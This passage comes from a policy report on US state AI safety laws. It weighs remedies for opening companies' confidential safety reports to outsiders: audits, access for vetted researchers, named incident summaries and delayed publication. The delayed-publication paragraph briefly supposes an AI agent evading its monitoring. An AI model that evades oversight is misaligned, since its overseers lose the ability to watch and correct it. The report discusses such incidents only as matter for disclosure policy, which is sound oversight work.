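Illinois also requires companies to make the summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable. Researchers could collect them automatically, but comparisons will remain difficult if each company uses different tests.

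The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Illinois's audits are compatible with that argument, since companies still write their own frameworks. Audits may also spread beyond Illinois. OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as a basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The research institute LawAI explains that GAAIA, a bill in Congress, would let a federal center set up its own system of independent audits.

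### Comparing the remedies

The table shows several ways California and New York could open confidential reports to outsiders, on the assumption that hazardous details would stay secret in each case.

| Remedy | What outsiders would gain | What they would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits with public summaries | A trained reader's view of whether the company followed its rules | The evidence, and any check on the state office |
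| Access for vetted researchers | Independent analysis of patterns across companies | The documents themselves |
| Named summaries of incidents | The basic facts of each reported failure | Incidents that the company did not report |
| Delayed publication | Fuller reports, once the danger has passed | Timely warnings |

Audits are the best way to check a company, because an auditor can look for evidence that the company left out of its filings. Audits don't show whether Cal OES read a report or acted on it. Outsiders need to know what the office received to judge that.

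Access for vetted researchers would help with both problems and would bring in expertise that the state lacks. The European Union already lets approved researchers apply for data from very large online platforms. In California, the legislature would have to authorize such access expressly, so that sharing a report did not waive its exemption. It would also have to define independence carefully, because experts often move between companies, government and research groups. Since working on the Carnegie Endowment's November report, one writer has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. That does not discredit their work, but a company might reasonably object if its confidential reports went to a researcher who was about to join a competitor.

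Incident summaries that named the company would help other developers and the public most. Each could state in a few sentences the date, what the model did and whether the company had fixed the problem. The company would have less reason to complain than if the state published its whole report, and journalists would know which questions to ask. A company might respond by defining incidents more narrowly, so this remedy would work best alongside audits that looked for unreported incidents.

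Delayed publication works for information that becomes less sensitive over time. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a software flaw before they publish the details. An AI developer could likewise describe how an agent evaded its monitoring after fixing the weakness. Instructions for making a pathogen are still dangerous after ten years, so a fixed publication deadline would need an exception for them.

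For models used inside companies, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that developers publish redacted versions of the quarterly summaries they already send to the state. This would take little extra work, and any company could start without a new law. Outsiders could then see which companies had assessed their internal models, but they would learn little more if the summaries were vague.

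Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen the network of organizations that can evaluate AI models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Useful audits depend on the first goal, since a legal duty to hire an expert achieves little if there are too few experts. Better reports to the government would help officials spot a danger, but other developers could learn from them only if the state passed on the lessons. It would be sensible to start with named incident summaries, which require few specialists, and add audits as more qualified organizations become available.
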